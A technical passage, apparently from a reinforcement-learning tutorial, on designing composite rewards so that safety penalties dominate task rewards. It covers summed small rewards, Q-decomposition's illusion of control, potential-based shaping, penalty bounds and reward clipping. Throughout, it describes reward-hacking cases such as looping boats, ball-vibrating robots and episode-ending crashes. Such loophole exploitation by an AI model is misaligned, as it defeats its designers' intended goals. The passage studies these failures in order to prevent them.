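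The boat example shows the effect of repetition, but it doesn't show small rewards outweighing a safety penalty, because OpenAI mentions no penalty for crashing and no separate reward for finishing. Adding a reward for finishing might not have been enough. If circling earned 0.1 a step, its discounted return would be 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A bonus for a finish 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, so, ignoring targets on the way, any bonus below about 27 would be worth less than circling in the lagoon.

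OpenAI suggested three remedies: learning from human demonstrations, having people rate episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. The researchers saw a risk in the last remedy, because if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, an agent might also treat it as minor where the stakes are much higher.

A reward that the agent can collect repeatedly also gives it a reason not to finish its task. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a lecture on guidance rewards, gives the example of a robot footballer that earns a reward for scoring and a smaller one for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. The reward for touching the ball may be tiny compared with the reward for a goal, but the robot can collect it many times before it could score once.

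### Many small rewards at once

Now suppose the belt is gone and the spill lies on a short cut. Taking it improves twelve minor signals by 0.1 each, including travel time, battery use, tyre wear, noise and punctuality. None of these gains alone outweighs the penalty of 1, but together they add 1.2, so the robot crosses the spill for a net gain of 0.2.

Testing the signals one at a time will not reveal the problem. If a designer trains the robot on the safety signal and any one of the others, it stays dry, because crossing scores $-0.9$. Removing one low-priority signal from the full set doesn't stop the robot from crossing, because the remaining eleven still add up to 1.1. The robot clearly prefers to stay out only after the designer removes three. If the team adds the low-priority signals one by one over several months, the robot starts crossing when they add the eleventh, and they may well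 blame that signal although it is no larger than the others.

The total is so large partly because the signals overlap. Travel time, battery use and tyre wear all depend on the length of the trip, so all three favour the short cut. If the twelve signals were unrelated, some would probably count against crossing. With eight in favour and four against, the total would be only 0.4. Before adding a signal, the designer should check whether existing signals already reward the same behaviour.

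Small rewards add up across signals and across steps, and the two effects multiply. Twelve signals worth 0.01 a step each are small beside a penalty of 1, but if crossing the spill makes all of them available, their total exceeds the penalty after nine steps.

### Ending the episode to avoid a cost

Designers often penalize every step slightly to make an agent hurry. This can make a hazard attractive if it ends the episode. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each step and 1 for driving into the spill, which ends the episode because the robot has to wait for someone to fetch it. With 15 steps left, the total penalty is 1.5 for continuing and 1 for driving into the spill. Without discounting, driving into the spill gives the higher return whenever more than ten steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for the 15 steps is still about 1.4.

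A reward for reaching the depot may make driving into the spill the worse option, but only once the robot knows how to reach the depot. If the depot is 15 steps away and gives a reward of 1, carrying on returns $-0.5$, which is better than the $-1$ for driving into the spill. Early in training, though, a robot with a limit of 200 steps may almost never find the depot. It expects a return of nearly $-20$ if it keeps trying, so it learns to drive into the spill. Its episodes then end after a few steps, which leaves it little chance to discover the depot. The robot can therefore learn the wrong policy even though the right one has a higher composite return.

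The warning sign is that episodes get shorter while the number of deliveries doesn't change. A designer who looks only at average return may miss it, because the average improves from about $-20$ to about $-1$.

One remedy is to keep applying the per-step penalty after the accident until the episode would otherwise have ended. With 15 steps left, driving into the spill then brings a total penalty of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for carrying on, so the agent no longer gains from the accident.

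### Adding values that the agent learned separately

In the examples so far, the robot enters the spill because the composite reward favours that route. Another design can lead it there even when the composite reward favours the dry route.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split an agent into several subagents, each with its own reward signal and learning process. Each subagent reports a $Q$ value for every available action, which is the return it expects on its own signal if that action is taken. A central arbitrator adds the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the largest total. This can make learning easier because a subagent may need to know only part of the state. For example, a subagent for battery use can ignore where the parcels are.

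The result depends on how the subagents learn. The standard method, Q-learning, moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward just received on signal $i$, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action available there. The maximum means that the agent's later actions will be the best ones for signal $i$. That is correct for an agent with only one signal, but with several, the arbitrator chooses the later actions and may choose differently.

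Suppose the robot can either collect five parcels on the main floor or drive down a one-way ramp. At the bottom, it can leave by a dry exit without any parcels, or cross a spill and collect twelve. The safety subagent values the ramp at 0 because the robot could take the dry exit, and the task subagent values it at 1.2 because the robot could cross the spill, but no single policy achieves both values.

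| Option | Safety | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main floor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ramp, as separate Q-learners value it | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ramp, then dry exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp, then spill | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The robot drives down the ramp for an expected total of 1.2. At the bottom, crossing scores 0.2 and leaving scores 0, so it crosses. A robot trained directly on the sum would have stayed on the main floor. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) calls this error the *illusion of control*, a term from Russell and Zimdars.

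In general, adding the best value for each signal gives at least as much as the best total that a single action can achieve:

$$\sum_i\max_{a}Q_i(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a}\sum_i Q_i(s,a).$$

The two sides are equal when one action is best for every signal. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues point out in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the agent therefore overestimates the value of states where its learners have different best actions. This is especially bad for a ranked set of signals, because those are the states where the ranking matters.

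#### Stalling between goals

The same error can stop an agent from doing anything useful. In a small example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent can achieve one goal for a reward of $r_1$, achieve another for $r_2$, or wait. Achieving either goal ends the episode. The learner for the first goal values waiting at $\gamma r_1$, since the agent could achieve that goal on the next step, and the learner for the second goal likewise values it at $\gamma r_2$. Waiting therefore has a total value of $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$. If this is more than the larger of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent keeps waiting forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*.

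The agent can stall even when the second goal is much less important than the first. With rewards of 1 and 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting scores 1.089 and the first goal alone scores 1, so the agent keeps waiting and achieves neither. At that discount factor, any second goal worth more than about 1 per cent of the first makes the agent stall.

Choosing at random between equally good actions does not help, because waiting scores strictly higher. The agent may also wander within a group of similar states without ever completing a goal, which is harder to spot in a log than standing still.

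In another example, the agent has fruit two steps away to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. Each step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. Pushing against the wall scores $3\gamma^2$, while moving towards a fruit scores $\gamma+2\gamma^3$. Pushing against the wall therefore scores higher whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, for example, the scores are 2.43 and 2.36.

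A lower discount factor can prevent this. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur in a deterministic task if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is one third, so the agent looks only about one and a half steps ahead. The guarantee does not apply to the warehouse because the safety signal there is negative.

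One experiment tested these ideas in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze with 75 possible fruit positions, each of which has a 50 per cent chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of -10. Each possible fruit position had its own learner. When these learners used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It avoided the ghosts perfectly but did barely better than a simple baseline, so measuring only safety would have missed its poor overall performance.

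At a discount factor of 0.4, Pac-Boy played almost optimally, partly because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. But when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, it could no longer reliably detect distant fruit.

Laroche and colleagues also tried learners that valued each action as if all later actions would be random. This removes attractors but exaggerates danger, since random moves near a ghost often run into it. Pac-Boy rarely collected all the fruit, and they expect such an agent to refuse to cross a bridge.

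#### Learning under the joint policy

The repair is for every learner to calculate its values under the policy that the agent will really follow. Russell and Zimdars do this with Sarsa, a learning algorithm that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next:

$$r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a'),\qquad a'=\text{the arbitrator's choice in } s'.$$

All the learners now use the same $a'$, so their values add up to the expected total for a single policy. For the robot at the ramp, the safety value becomes $-1$ and the task value stays at 1.2. The total of 0.2 is less than the 0.5 available on the main floor, so the robot stays there.

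Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches a policy that is optimal for the sum of the rewards when the learners use Sarsa, but not when they use separate Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method, in which each learner estimates the value of the arbitrator's policy. Their proof requires every learner to observe the full state, because a learner that observes only part of it cannot fully predict what the arbitrator will do. In Pac-Boy, where each learner observed only the agent's position and its own fruit, the method still came close to optimal play. It also outperformed Q-learning when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance.

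Learning under the joint policy optimises the sum of the rewards, so it does not create priorities. If the spill below the ramp hides 18 parcels instead of 12, the ramp is worth $-1+1.8=0.8$, and the robot drives down and crosses. Its values are now accurate, and any agent trained on that composite reward would do the same. Rietz and colleagues therefore transform the values of the higher-priority signals before adding them, so that the agent can no longer choose actions that violate the priorities.

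### Guidance rewards and the bicycle

Designers add some minor rewards only to guide an agent that would rarely reach its goal by chance, a practice known as *reward shaping*.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

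Klassen reduces the problem to a short track where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forwards gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 every two steps, and without discounting this eventually adds up to more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step away from the goal fixes this. A step forwards still gives 2, but a step back now gives −4, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

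Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this solution. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which could represent how close the state is to the goal. On each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the additional reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

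$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In an endless episode with discounting and bounded potentials, the first term also shrinks to 0. The shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from the same starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

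Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent makes the same updates throughout learning if, instead of receiving shaping rewards, it starts with the potentials as its initial $Q$ values. Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to an initial guess that experience can correct. The best guess is the optimal value of each state. In Klassen's example of a grid where a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a reasonable approximation is the negative distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad guess can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr notes, but it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

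The guarantee depends on two details that are easy to get wrong in code. One is the potential of the state where an episode ends. Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 3 beside the depot, and a spill next to the depot ends the episode. If the spill also has a potential of 3, a robot that drives into it gains 3 from shaping and loses 1 for the spill. Its total of 2 is better than the 0 it would get by staying at the start. If the spill has a potential of 0, the last step subtracts the 3 and the robot's total is $-1$.

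The other detail is the factor $\gamma$, which Parr says people sometimes leave out. Without it, the robot gains 3 by moving to a state with a potential of 3 and loses 3 by moving back, but the loss comes a step later and so counts for slightly less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each round trip earns 0.03. Repeating the trip forever is worth about 1.5, more than the penalty for the spill.

A guidance reward that is not based on a potential may leave the optimal policy unchanged in one environment, but it will change it in others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. DeepMind (2020) uses the CoastRunners boat as an example of shaping without a potential. If the shaping reward had been based on a potential that measured progress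 around the course, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing overall. The designers would still have needed a reward for finishing, since potentials alone give every policy the same return.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) compares the two kinds of guidance on a walking robot. It warns that naively written rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and make the robot's performance erratic if the designer doesn't tune them properly.

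Potential-based shaping cannot correct the reward it supplements. If 15 parcels outweigh the spill before shaping, they still do afterward. Shaping is also unsuitable for minor concerns that matter in themselves, such as saving energy. If a designer used the battery's charge as the potential, the robot would lose reward as it drained the battery. But the total shaping reward would be the same however much energy it used, so the robot would have no lasting reason to save any.

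## Working out how large each reward must be

A spill penalty of 1 is too small whenever the robot can gain more than 1 by crossing, whether that gain comes from parcels, a conveyor belt or a dozen small savings. In a finite problem, the designer can calculate a large enough safety weight from the largest possible task gain and the smallest possible safety loss.

### A weight that is large enough

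Let the composite return be $WJ_1+J_2$, where $J_1$ is the expected safety return and $J_2$ the expected task return. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under strict priority, so that no policy is safer and no equally safe policy has a higher task return. The weight depends on two numbers:

- $R$ is the largest possible gain in task return, the gap between the highest and the lowest $J_2$ of any policy.
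- $g$ is the smallest non-zero loss in safety return, the smallest positive value of $J_1(\pi^*)-J_1(\pi)$ among policies that never randomise.

A non-random policy $\pi$ that is less safe than $\pi^*$ loses at least $g$ and gains at most $R$. The composite return of $\pi^*$ is therefore higher by

$$W\,[J_1(\pi^*)-J_1(\pi)]-[J_2(\pi)-J_2(\pi^*)]\ \ge\ Wg-R,$$

which is positive if $Wg>R$. Policies that are as safe as $\pi^*$ differ from it only in task return, where it is already the best. Randomising doesn't help, because the composite return of a randomised policy is an average of the returns of non-random ones. Any weight above $R/g$ is thus sufficient. With at most 20 parcels behind the spill, $R$ is 2 and $g$ is 1, so the weight must exceed 2, and the 2.5 used earlier was enough.

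The rule can set the weight higher than necessary, because the policy with the smallest safety loss may not be the one with the largest task gain. Suppose the robot can cross the spill to deliver 15 more parcels, or take a damp route that adds one parcel and a 1 per cent chance of slipping into the spill. Then $R=1.5$ and $g=0.01$, so the rule requires a weight above 150. But the crossing gains 1.5 for a safety loss of 1, and the damp route gains 0.1 for a loss of 0.01, so any weight above 10 rules out both. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of task gain to safety loss of any single policy.

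A designer can seldom compute that ratio, or $g$, by listing the policies, because even a map with 20 states and four actions has more than a trillion. $R$ is easier to bound. If the task reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, $R$ is at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. For example, the bound is 10 when the reward at each step is between 0 and 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$.

If $g$ is unknown or extremely small, the designer can choose a tolerable safety loss instead. A policy that maximises the composite return scores at least as high as $\pi^*$, so $W$ times its safety loss cannot exceed its task gain, which is at most $R$. Its safety loss is therefore at most $R/W$. If 15 parcels are at stake and the designer will accept one crossing in a thousand episodes, a weight of 15,000 is enough. This argument also covers robots with infinitely many actions, for which $g$ may be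 zero. If training ends $\eta$ below the best composite return, the bound becomes $(R+\eta)/W$.

### Three or more levels

With more signals, the designer sets the weights from the lowest priority up, because each weight must be large enough for its signal to outweigh all the lower-priority signals combined. Suppose the robot puts safety first, parcels second and battery savings third, and the composite return is $W_1J_1+W_2J_2+J_3$. One crossing lowers the safety return by 1, so $g_1=1$. One parcel is worth 0.1, so $g_2=0.1$ among equally safe policies. The robot can gain at most 1.5 each from parcels and battery savings, so $R_2=R_3=1.5$.

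A single parcel has to be worth more than all the battery savings together. That requires $0.1\,W_2>1.5$, so $W_2$ must exceed 15, and the designer picks 16. All the parcels together are now worth $16\times1.5=24$. One crossing must cost more than the parcels and the battery savings combined:

$$W_1g_1>W_2R_2+R_3=24+1.5=25.5.$$

A weight of 26 is enough to give safety strict priority on this map. Scaled to add up to one, the weights 26, 16 and 1 become roughly 0.60, 0.37 and 0.02. On other maps, even a scaled safety weight of 0.95 would be too small.

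Setting one weight higher than necessary, as a precaution, means the weights above it must be larger too. If the designer chooses $W_2=100$ and leaves $W_1$ at 26, fifteen parcels are worth 150 and the robot crosses. To prevent this, $W_1$ would have to exceed 151.5. The weights also grow quickly with the number of signals. If every level has a largest gain of 1.5 and a smallest loss of 0.1, the weights for the three levels above the lowest must exceed 15, 240 and 3,840, in ascending order of priority.

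### Unlikely and distant hazards

Since $g$ is a loss in expected, discounted return, it is smaller when the hazard is less likely or more distant. The table gives the weight needed to outweigh a task gain of 1.5 that the robot collects immediately.

| Hazard | Smallest loss $g$ | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate | 1 | 1.5 |
| Probability 0.01, immediate | 0.01 | 150 |
| Certain, 100 steps away, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.366 | 4.1 |
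| Probability 0.01, 100 steps away, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.00366 | 410 |
| Certain, 100 steps away, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.0000266 | about 56,500 |

A probability of 0.01 multiplies the required weight by 100. A delay of 100 steps multiplies it by about 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.99, but by more than 37,000 at 0.9. Lowering the discount factor kept the robot away from the conveyor belt because the belt's rewards came after the crossing. Here the reward comes before the accident, so lowering the discount factor has the opposite effect.

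The relevant probability, $g$, is the difference between the probabilities of an accident under two policies. If one route leads to an accident in 2 per cent of episodes and another in 2.1 per cent, $g$ is only 0.001, even though accidents are not especially rare on either route. A designer who based the penalty only on how often accidents happen would set it about twenty times too low.

### A bound for hazards that end the task

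Several researchers have proposed rules that don't require a list of policies. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, observe that an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car may be travelling too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They call such a state *irrecoverable* and assume that the accident follows within $H$ steps, for instance the time the car would need to brake to a halt. The engineer has to list only the accidents, because identifying the irrecoverable states would require knowing how the car moves.

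In their model, nothing is random and an accident is permanent. The agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and receives $-C$ at every step. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the charges begin, while an agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step. After multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$, one finds that the safe action is always better if

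$$(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H}C<r_{\min},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the charge $C$ must exceed 0.106 if the accident comes within 10 steps and 1.73 if it can take 100. These values can be small because the charge recurs forever. Most training code instead ends the episode at an accident and subtracts a penalty once. The equivalent single penalty is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or about 10.6 and 173, so using 0.106 as the single penalty would make it 100 times too small.

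The bound also assumes that the agent earns nothing after the accident. If it could keep collecting up to 1 per step, as the warehouse robot does beyond the spill, the largest gain would be 100, and a single penalty 10 steps away would have to exceed $100/0.904$, or about 111. The same figure applies when the rewards are costs between $-1$ and 0, even if the accident ends the task, because crashing then lets the agent avoid up to 100 in future costs.

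Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random hazards. Suppose that a safe action leads to an accident with probability at most $p$ in the long run, and a risky one does so within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their main condition is

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^{H})-(1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^{H}-p}.$$

With $p=0.01$, $q=0.05$, $H=10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty must exceed about 27, roughly 256 times the figure when an accident is certain. The denominator is again a difference in risk and must be positive. Thomas and colleagues define a risky action as one whose long-run risk is at least $p$, and they note that $q$ then cannot be larger than $p$. This makes the denominator negative, so no penalty is large enough. The condition is useful only where dangerous actions are clearly riskier than safe ones.

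The experiments used the bound in an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and predicts the next 10 steps with it. The algorithm takes $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ from the rewards it has observed and updates $C$ by the formula. It was tested on four simulated robots that had to run forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. It earned similar or better returns than several model-free methods for safe learning, with a fraction of the violations. A version with $C=0$ also learned efficiently but had more accidents. The bound guarantees safety for the best policy in a deterministic world. These results are evidence that it also gives a reasonable penalty for a learning agent, although the robots still fell while they were learning.

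### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that makes the agent as safe as it can be whatever the task rewards are, provided those rewards stay within a known range. They consider episodes without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their rule uses two properties of the environment:

- The *diameter* $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
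- The *controllability* $K$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, measured for each pair of policies in the state where they differ most.

Read literally, the definition of $K$ gives zero as soon as two policies are equally safe, so one has to leave such pairs out. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be lower than both $r_{\min}$ and

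$$-(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}.$$

They call the lower of these two numbers the *Minmax penalty*. It is another form of the sufficient weight, because $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})D$ bounds the gain in task return and $K$ stands for the smallest loss of safety.

A chain of four states illustrates this. The agent starts in $s_0$ and should reach the goal $s_3$ through $s_2$, while $s_1$ is unsafe. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $1-p$ and to $s_1$ with probability $p$, and action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. From $s_2$, the agent reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ at each step and otherwise stays there. Every step carries a penalty of 1, except a step into $s_1$, which carries a penalty of $P$ instead.

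At $p=0$ nothing is random. The safe route costs 2, so the agent takes it once $P$ exceeds 2. At $p=0.25$, getting from $s_2$ to the goal takes $4/3$ steps on average, and the expected returns from the start are

$$a_1:\ -\tfrac14P-\tfrac34\big(1+\tfrac43\big)=-0.25P-1.75,\qquad a_2:\ -\tfrac34P-\tfrac14\big(1+\tfrac43\big)\approx-0.75P-0.58.$$

The safer action $a_1$ is better when $P$ exceeds about 2.33. The diameter is 2, the controllability is $0.75-0.25=0.5$ and the rewards range from $-1$ to 0, so the Minmax penalty is $-4$, which is larger in magnitude than necessary. At $p=0.4$, the Minmax formula gives $-10$, although a magnitude of about 2.67 would be enough.

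The theorem in the 2023 version states that, whatever the task rewards, every unsafe reward below the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe and every unsafe reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. The chain contradicts the second claim, because at $p=0.25$ a penalty of 3 is smaller than 4, yet the safe policy is still optimal. An agent also needs no penalty if its task reward favours the safe goal strongly enough. In a revision with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replaced the exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound. They now define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works for all task rewards in the range, and they prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard.

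Their practical algorithm avoids both $D$ and $K$. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest minus the highest as its reward. This sets controllability to 1, which is correct only if nothing is random. They argue that in a noisy environment, each accident reduces the lowest estimate and so makes the next penalty larger.

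One experiment tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid world with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. With more randomness, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer route, but it still failed more often because it started right next to the lava.

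A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots and obstacles. A collision ended the episode and gave a reward of $-1$, which the proposed method replaced with its learned penalty. A standard learning algorithm and two algorithms that limit accidents through an explicit constraint all reached high returns but failed often, even when the constraint allowed no accidents. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns.

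*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the latest work by the same group, keeps the same rule and presents its simplicity as the main attraction, since it fits any base algorithm and adds no setting to tune. The rule may leave very little margin, though. On the chain at $p=0.25$, an agent with exact value estimates would gradually raise its penalty towards 2.33 without passing it, and at 2.33 the two actions are equally good. Real estimates fluctuate, and because the agent remembers the lowest one, noise will often push the penalty past 2.33. The method's safety then depends partly on errors in learning, so a designer who uses it should still measure how often the trained agent fails.

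### Tiers instead of measurements

The rules so far need some knowledge of the environment, such as how long an accident can take to arrive. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, offer one that needs only the discount factor. The designer sorts states into obstacles, goals and everything else, which they call the background. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task, and the rewards must satisfy

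$$r_{\text{obstacle}}<\frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma}<r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the return from wandering forever. If reaching the goal is worth more than that, reaching it sooner is always better. If hitting an obstacle is worth less than that, hitting it later is always better.

A designer can easily rank the three rewards correctly and still break this rule. Zhou and colleagues use a small textbook grid with one goal and one lava square, at a discount factor of 0.9. Rewards of $-1$ for lava, $-0.9$ for each background step and 0 for the goal are in the right order, but wandering forever gives a return of $-9$, so an agent far from the goal does better by walking into the lava.

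They drew 1,000 random sets of rewards that ranked lava below background and background below goal. In 90.5 per cent of cases the resulting policy was *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that some other policy was at least as likely to have reached the goal by every point in time, no more likely to have hit the lava, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards and on this one grid, but it is strong evidence against choosing rewards by rank alone. When the rewards obey the rule, the optimal policy is never dominated in any environment of this kind.

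That guarantee is weaker than giving safety priority. Suppose the obstacle is lava with a reward of $-1$, the background gives 0 and the goal gives 1, which satisfies the rule. The agent can stay where it is or take a short path that leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the lava with probability 0.1. Staying is safer but never reaches the goal, so neither policy dominates the other. Ignoring discounting, the path scores $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and staying scores 0, so the agent takes the path. It would prefer staying only if the lava penalty exceeded 9, which is $R/g$ with $R=0.9$ and $g=0.1$.

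For more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues require

$$r_1<\frac{r_2}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_3}{(1-\gamma)^2}<\dots<\frac{r_k}{(1-\gamma)^{k-1}}\le0,$$

where $r_1$ belongs to the worst tier. At a discount factor of 0.99, each tier must be more than 100 times as bad as the one above it. In their example with five tiers, the rewards are 0, $-5$, $-505$, $-50{,}505$ and $-5{,}050{,}505$.

In the grid worlds they tested, agents with tiered rewards learned faster than agents penalized by 1 for every step, and adding tiers usually helped. With neural networks, the size of the rewards became a problem. Scaling the rewards to lie between $-1$ and 0 left the second-best of the five tiers worth about $-0.000001$, almost the same as the best. For these experiments they therefore lowered the discount factor to 0.5, which makes the five rewards range only from 0 to $-75$ but means the agent looks only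 about two steps ahead. Even with the lower discount factor, using more than five tiers slowed learning in a task with four connected rooms.

### What a very large penalty costs

If a weight of 26 is sufficient, so is 26,000, and the best policy is the same. However, the size of the weight affects how well an agent can learn that policy. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the return grew more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same pattern in the lava grid.

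Part of the reason is noise. A penalty $P$ that is incurred in 1 per cent of episodes adds a standard deviation of about $0.1P$ to the return. At $P=150$ that is 15, ten times the combined value of the fifteen parcels in the warehouse. The robot would have to average about 100 episodes to reduce the noise to the value of all the parcels, and more than 20,000 to reduce it to the value of one. It also has a 37 per cent chance of completing the first 100 episodes without an accident, and a larger penalty does not help it learn about the hazard until it has had one.

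The noise mostly disappears once the robot keeps to dry routes, but by then it may have learned to avoid too much. One early accident can make a useful corridor look terrible, and if the robot stops using it, it gets no further evidence about it. Noise can also make the robot take too many risks. Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, so a risky action that has been lucky so far may look like the best one. This error grows in proportion to the penalty.

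When a neural network estimates returns, errors in predicting large penalties can obscure small rewards. If it estimates a return of $-150$ with an error of 1 per cent, the error is 1.5, which equals the total reward for all fifteen parcels. Training usually minimises the squared error, so a few large penalties dominate the adjustments, and the network learns little about battery use or parcels until it predicts accidents well.

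Large penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in detecting the hazard. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports a spill once every thousand steps while the robot is driving. With a penalty of 150, the false alarms subtract an average of 0.15 per step, more than the 0.1 reward for a parcel. A robot that can collect at most one parcel per step would do best to stand still.

Some agents are timid because the penalty works as intended. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe their trained agents as very risk-averse, and note that with a single maximum penalty, breaking a vase is penalized as heavily as hitting a baby. Thomas and colleagues' theory called for training the agent on the worst outcome that any of its learned models predicted, but this made the agent overly conservative and it explored too little. Training on the average prediction worked better in practice.

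The drawbacks of a large penalty also depend on which episodes it applies to. Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state and penalise only episodes that exceed the permitted total. They state that raising the penalty in this design always guarantees a policy that respects the limit. An agent that stays within the limit never receives the penalty, so the penalty's size does not distort comparisons among acceptable policies. In the warehouse, by contrast, a robot that must sometimes pass near a spill is penalised for every unlucky slip, even when its overall risk is acceptable.

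### Making a smaller penalty sufficient

The required weight is $R/g$, so a designer can also lower it by changing the reward to make $R$ smaller or $g$ larger. If an accident becomes inevitable long before it happens, applying the penalty at the point of no return removes the effect of the delay. In the table, this lowers the required weight from 410 to 150 for an unlikely hazard 100 steps away. The designer has to know where that point is, which for a fast car depends on speed, load and road surface.

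For an unlikely hazard, the designer can penalise the risk instead of the accident. If a route has a 1 per cent chance of a spill, penalising a robot 1.5 each time it takes the route gives the same expected return as penalising it 150 for each spill, but with almost none of the noise. The penalty is only as accurate as the risk estimate. If the true risk is 1 per cent and the designer estimates it at 0.1 per cent, the penalty is 0.15, and the reward for two parcels is enough to outweigh it.

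Limiting the lower-priority reward reduces $R$. If parcels earn nothing after the tenth, $R$ is 1 no matter how many parcels the spill hides, and any weight above 1 keeps the robot from a certain, immediate crossing. The state must include the number of parcels collected so far, because the value of the next one depends on it. The robot also has no reason to fetch an eleventh parcel, even by a dry route.

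## How clipping, normalisation and ease of learning override the weights

An agent may not follow the designer's weights, even if they make the right policy score highest. Many learning algorithms cap or rescale the reward to keep training stable, which can change the signals' relative weights. Even when the relative weights stay the same, the agent may learn an easy signal long before the important one.

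### Clipping and rescaling in Atari games

The problem dates back to DQN, a 2015 program that combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play many Atari video games. Some of these games award single points and others thousands. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the size of each update in many algorithms grows in proportion to the return, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail in another. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

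Clipping makes a penalty of −100 identical to a penalty of −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that DQN clips both rewards to 1. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), scores were still good because collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, suits many Atari games.

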